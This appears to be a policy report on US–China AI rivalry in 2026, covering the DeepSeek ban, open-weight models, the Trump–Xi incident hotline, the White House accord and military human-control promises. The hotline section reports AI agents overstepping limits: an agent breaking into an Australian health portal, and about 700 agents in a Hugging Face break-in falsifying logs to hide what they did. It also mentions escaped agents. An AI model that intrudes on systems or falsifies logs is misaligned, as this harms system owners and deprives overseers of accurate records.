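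Alibaba may have kept its latest flagship model closed for reasons other than safety. Webster notes that Alibaba also withheld its best model earlier in 2026, probably to sell more cloud services, and then resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8.

Webster expects Beijing to step in only if it sees a danger that it can't reduce in other ways and that outweighs the benefits of openness. A catastrophic cyberattack using a Chinese model might persuade it, and so might proof that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Chinese officials may also think they can wait. If their models are about half a year behind, American labs will probably run into new dangers first, and Beijing will have time to stop the next Chinese release. Waiting works only if American labs disclose what went wrong and Chinese officials recognise that a model is dangerous before its developer uploads it.

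If Beijing held its best models back for an extra six months, and no other developer published anything as good, criminals would have to wait about a year instead of six months for the abilities of a new American model. Software companies would have twice as long to fix flaws. But the Chinese government and its hackers could use the unpublished models in the meantime, because a government that can order a company to withhold its weights doesn't need them to be public. Amodei wrote for Anthropic in July that protectionist bans wouldn't address his main fear, that authoritarian governments will take the lead in AI.

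## What governments have done: restrictions, American open models and safety talks

The US government has banned DeepSeek from most of its civilian offices, and Trump and Xi have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. American companies have begun to publish more open-weight models. People who see the contest as zero-sum tend to prefer bans. Those who think America is losing users to free Chinese models want better free American ones, and those who fear that both countries could lose want agreements. So far the government's ban is narrow, American companies release open models when they find it profitable, and the agreements contain very few firm promises.

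### The DeepSeek order

On 24 July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. His department made the order public only on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order doesn't apply to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which buy their technology under separate rules. Private users can still download and run DeepSeek's models, as TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* points out.

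The department worries most about data. DeepSeek stores what its users type on servers in China, where the Chinese government can demand it, so an official who pasted a draft contract into the app might be showing it to Beijing. The department also cited research that found serious security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These are good reasons to avoid the app, but they don't apply to a copy of the model running on an agency's own servers.

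Yet the order also covers tools that other companies built with DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). If such a tool runs on American servers, the case for removing it depends on the department's other concerns, that the models may give biased answers or contain malware.

Deciding which tools the order covers could be hard. A supplier that uses Perplexity's retrained version of R1, or one of the Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, would need legal advice on whether the order applies to its product. Agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days of the order, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If the 60 days began when Mullin signed the order, they ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before it became public.

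The ban probably changed little inside the government. In 2025, FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* found that the Agriculture Department had recorded one attempt to open DeepSeek since January. NASA, the Navy, the Pentagon and several other agencies had already blocked it. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it doesn't stop an agency from using Qwen or Kimi. The ban may have more effect on software companies with both government and private customers, since some will drop DeepSeek altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of a product.

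China's foreign ministry replied that it opposes the "over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

### Would a wider ban work?

In their September warning about distillation, American security agencies named six Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The list includes the makers of nearly all the leading Chinese open-weight models. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns. The warning banned nothing, but the list would be an obvious starting point for sanctions or a trade blacklist.

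A ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The US government could stop American hosting companies from selling access to Kimi K3, which would affect most of the model's American users. But it would struggle to find every private copy, and criminals with a copy would ignore the ban, so law-abiding businesses would bear most of the burden.

A ban would make some American businesses pay much more. At the July prices that Artificial Analysis measured, a start-up running 100,000 average test tasks a month would spend $95,000 with K3 and $275,000 with Claude Fable 5. A competitor in Berlin could keep using K3. The start-up could limit the increase by moving its easier work to a cheaper American model. A ban would cost American businesses less if they had good American open-weight models to switch to.

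Chinese developers would lose less money from a ban than its supporters might hope. DeepSeek may earn nothing when an American host sells access to its model. Moonshot would lose licence fees from hosts, and both companies would lose their direct American customers. A ban might do more to reduce their future influence, because few American companies would build a product on a model they couldn't legally update.

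Extending the wording of the DeepSeek order to Moonshot would also cause trouble for American developers that have used Kimi K2.5, such as Cursor and Thinking Machines. Officials would have to decide whether the order covered these companies' products. Cursor's coding model is clearly built on Chinese weights, but Thinking Machines' open-weight model, Inkling, used a Chinese model's text only as training data. A broad rule could exclude Inkling, one of the American alternatives that would make a ban practical.

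### American open models

Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open weights in their July letter. Zuckerberg made his own case in August, the same month Meta released Muse Glimmer. Amazon published an open-weight model called Ergo in December.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, like Alibaba, can profit from free models by selling cloud computing or chips. That makes further American releases likely but not guaranteed. Meta pulled back from open releases even though developers relied on Llama.

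The Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, considers this uncertainty a chief reason developers choose Chinese models. In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), it complains that American open releases are one-off events, so nobody can plan around the next one. It also says that Chinese models win largely on price. Price explains why a developer would choose Qwen over Claude, but not over a free American model of similar quality and size. Uncertainty about future releases better explains that choice, though good American open models were also scarce for a long time.

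The institute proposes a trade. The leading labs want Congress to give them an antitrust "safe harbour", a legal protection that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law. The institute would extend that protection to cooperation on safety. In return, any lab that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This is still a proposal, so it does not bind any lab.

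The timing of the releases would matter a great deal. Suppose an American lab launches a closed model in January and publishes its weights after a delay, while Chinese labs publish free models that are always six months behind the American frontier.

| When the American lab publishes the weights | How the free American model compares with the best free Chinese one |
|---|---|
| April | 3 months ahead |
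| July | Level |
| The following January | 6 months behind |

Releasing the weights of a three-month-old American model would win back many developers but be expensive for the lab, while releasing those of a year-old model would win back few. Anthropic earns over 80% of its revenue from models less than six months old. If it waited six months before releasing a model's weights, it would put less than a fifth of its revenue directly at risk, though a free older model would also limit what it could charge for a new one.

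The quality of American open models will largely determine whether they narrow China's advantage or deepen the price race. Hosts already compete to sell Chinese models at prices close to the cost of running them, so an equally good American model couldn't push prices much lower. But it would give an alternative to schools that dislike Chinese censorship and banks that fear hidden flaws. China would lose some influence, and the closed American labs would lose little beyond what they were already losing to Chinese models.

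A free American model that was clearly better than the Chinese ones would be more disruptive. It would take some of the harder work that OpenAI and Anthropic now charge a premium for, leaving them less to spend on their next models. It would also help Chinese labs, which could study the weights and train on the model's outputs as much as they liked. Meta worried about this with Llama. Chinese labs would gain much less if American labs released only models that China could already match.

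Max von Thun's fear of a "safety cartel" applies to the safe harbour, as it does to any law that lets the largest labs cooperate. Regular open releases would give customers some protection, because labs that raised prices together would have to compete with their own older models. Congress would still need to define what the labs could discuss. Sharing details of accounts that seem to be distilling Claude is easy to defend, but an agreement about when to launch new products could protect the labs' profits as well as the public.

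### What Trump and Xi promised in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains two commitments about AI. The countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November, and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two commitments. Neither commitment requires anyone to test a model, limit its abilities or slow its development.

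The fact sheet calls the technology "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term is not evidence that the talks are about machines far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence".

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks, and they had held a first session by the time of the visit, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This puts two senior officials who meet often in charge, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about AI accidents.

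Trump and Xi wanted different things from their summit. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). Later that day, Xi told him that their countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete and should work together to prevent its misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

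A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed Amodei's proposal for pacing as unfair and called it an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, WBJB reports. The complaint has some merit, because Amodei wants American labs to slow down only as far as their lead allows and wants chip controls to extend that lead, so China would stay behind throughout. But pacing would slow American labs first, and he also proposes seeking an agreement with China. Beijing would have more reason to consider an offer in which both countries accepted the same tests and neither could use the delay to pull further ahead.

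### What the hotline needs in order to work

In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American broadcaster VOA, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says he thinks one likely reason to use the hotline would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Too low a threshold would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, but if it were too high, they would seldom use the hotline and might not trust it in a crisis.

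Triolo also says each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, since it can't warn its rival about an accident it hasn't heard of.

Suppose American AI agents shut down Chinese hospitals on 100 occasions. Half are accidents and half are deliberate attacks, and Chinese officials can't tell which is which. The US government calls after every accident it knows about. It also calls after one attack in five and lies that the attack was an accident.

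| | If companies report every accident | If they report half |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents followed by a call | 50 | 25 |
| Attacks followed by a false call | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents followed by silence | 0 | 25 |
| Attacks followed by silence | 40 | 40 |

If companies report every accident, 50 of the 60 calls are honest and silence always means an attack. If they report only half of their accidents, 25 of the 35 calls are honest, and 25 of the 65 silences are accidents. Chinese officials who assumed that American companies reported every accident would mistake those 25 for attacks, and might retaliate. A hotline with poor reporting could be more dangerous than no hotline, because without one, officials would treat silence as little evidence of an attack.

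Recent accidents suggest that reporting is a weakness. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A three-month delay would make a warning useless in a crisis. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. After an incident like that, even an honest company might need days to work out what its agents had done.

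A good hotline would therefore have to carry uncertain early warnings as well as finished reports. An American official could say that an agent had escaped and might be in Chinese systems, then call again with details. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. Protecting it could be difficult, because a full account of how an agent broke into one hospital would also show how to break into others.

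On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have announced that the session due in November took place.

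### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six American technology leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese company or official signed the accord.

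The accord is one page long. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, including for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promise to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and to make a committee of independent directors responsible for making sure problems get fixed. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

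For now, nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord sets no common test and appoints no common auditor, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they do, a lab can keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor. The auditors also report to the company's own board, so their audits don't give the government the accident reports it needs for the hotline.

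The accord could still reduce the pressure on American labs to skip precautions, because the largest of them have now promised the same kinds of checks. Anthropic probably has to change least, since it had committed to embedded evaluators more than two weeks earlier. Companies that had done less outside testing may have to change more.

Meta will find the promise to monitor its models in use especially hard to keep, since it can't see what people do with downloaded copies of Muse Glimmer. The companies will have to specify in their future standards how much testing before release makes up for this.

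At the ceremony for the accord, Trump still described AI as a race. He repeated that whoever wins, wins, and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

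This would be a more substantial promise than anything they made in September, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains it. Xi spoke more broadly in his published remarks, saying the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent's account does not define "major" or "involved", and neither side has explained how the arrangement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

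A person can be involved without having much control. An officer who must approve 1,000 targets in a day has less than a minute and a half for each, which is too little time to check what the software recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. He said China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, so requiring careful human review would mean giving up speed it wants.

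The Chinese account of the meeting also mentions greater cooperation on AI and developing an "action plan" for stable relations, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Both commitments leave the details for later. The two leaders may have another chance to discuss them in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami.

A wider treaty looks unlikely soon. Beijing wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, while Trump used the Shenzhen summit to reject "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks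 China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes agreement harder on anything that affects the competition.

### Which agreements could rivals keep?

Agreements between rivals are easiest to keep when neither side loses much if the other breaks them. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, but one that warns its rival about an accident and gets no warning in return loses very little. The agreements below are ordered roughly from easiest to keep to hardest.

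| Agreement | Why rivals might still want it | What each would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange testing methods | An accident in either country could spread to the other | Whether the tests work, which it can try on its own models |
| Warn each other about accidents | Neither wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack | Whether the warning is true and companies report accidents promptly |
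| Keep help with biological weapons and major cyberattacks away from criminals | Either country could be a victim | What released models can do, and how well their safeguards work |
| Require human approval for major attacks | Neither wants software to start a war | How secret military systems work in practice |
| Slow the training of the most capable models | Both gain time for safety work | Who has advanced chips and what they are doing with them |

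Countries that barely trust each other can still exchange tests of AI models if they choose them carefully. A test of whether a model obeys a command to shut down reveals little of military value. A detailed test of whether a model can design a virus might reveal something about how to do it, so governments could share the general method and keep the dangerous questions secret.

Open weights make it easier to check compliance with an agreement on criminal use of AI. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 itself instead of trusting Z.ai's published scores, and China could do the same with an American open-weight model. Inspectors would need special access to test a closed model this thoroughly, especially one that the lab hadn't released. But open weights would also make the agreement harder to carry out, because a developer that found a problem after release couldn't withdraw the model.

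Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government control, according to Yeni Şafak. These are sensible subjects for rivals, since keeping such weapons from criminals would not stop either country from competing with the other. Both governments would probably still want hacking tools for their own spies, so they would give up much less by limiting what companies release to the public than by limiting what they themselves could use.

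Military promises are much harder to verify. An inspector might see an approval button in a command centre, but couldn't be sure that in a war the software would wait for someone to press it. Both sides may keep such a promise anyway, because generals don't want to lose control of their weapons. The promise is weakest where waiting for a person could lose a battle, as in defence against a swarm of drones.

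A slowdown would need the most intrusive checks. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors might need electricity records, lists of chips and some way to see what the chips were computing without copying the company's secrets. Even then, a lab could rent chips in a third country. Short delays would need less checking, because a country with a six-month lead could tolerate a few weeks of cheating by the other side.

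### How the responses get in each other's way

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders still met and promised more cooperation on AI, so chip controls don't prevent modest talks.

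American chip controls could do more damage to an agreement that depends on counting chips. The more chips Chinese companies hide to get around the controls, the harder it becomes to show that China is keeping a promise to slow down, even if it is. Washington could offer to relax some controls in exchange for a full list of China's chips and regular inspections, but this would give up part of the lead that the controls protect.

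American open models also make some safety agreements harder to keep. If the two governments agreed to pause the training of more capable models, people could go on training models whose weights they had already downloaded. They would need a lot of computing power to match a frontier lab, so inspectors could concentrate on large data centres. But smaller projects could add dangerous skills to a strong open model without attracting attention.

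A fixed schedule for American releases could create a similar conflict. Suppose a lab has to publish a model in July, but evaluators find in June that it can help people break into power stations. Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, the lab would have to wait until the model passed. The lab might lose users to a Chinese model during the delay, and the delay would protect power companies only if no equally dangerous model was already public. An agreement with China to run the same tests before release would make the lab less likely to lose users, because Chinese developers would have to wait too.

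Bessent wants to both compete and cooperate. In his interview after the Shenzhen meeting, he said American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That leaves little room for a long slowdown, but the US could still exchange shutdown tests with China or warn Beijing about an escaped agent without American labs losing much of their lead.
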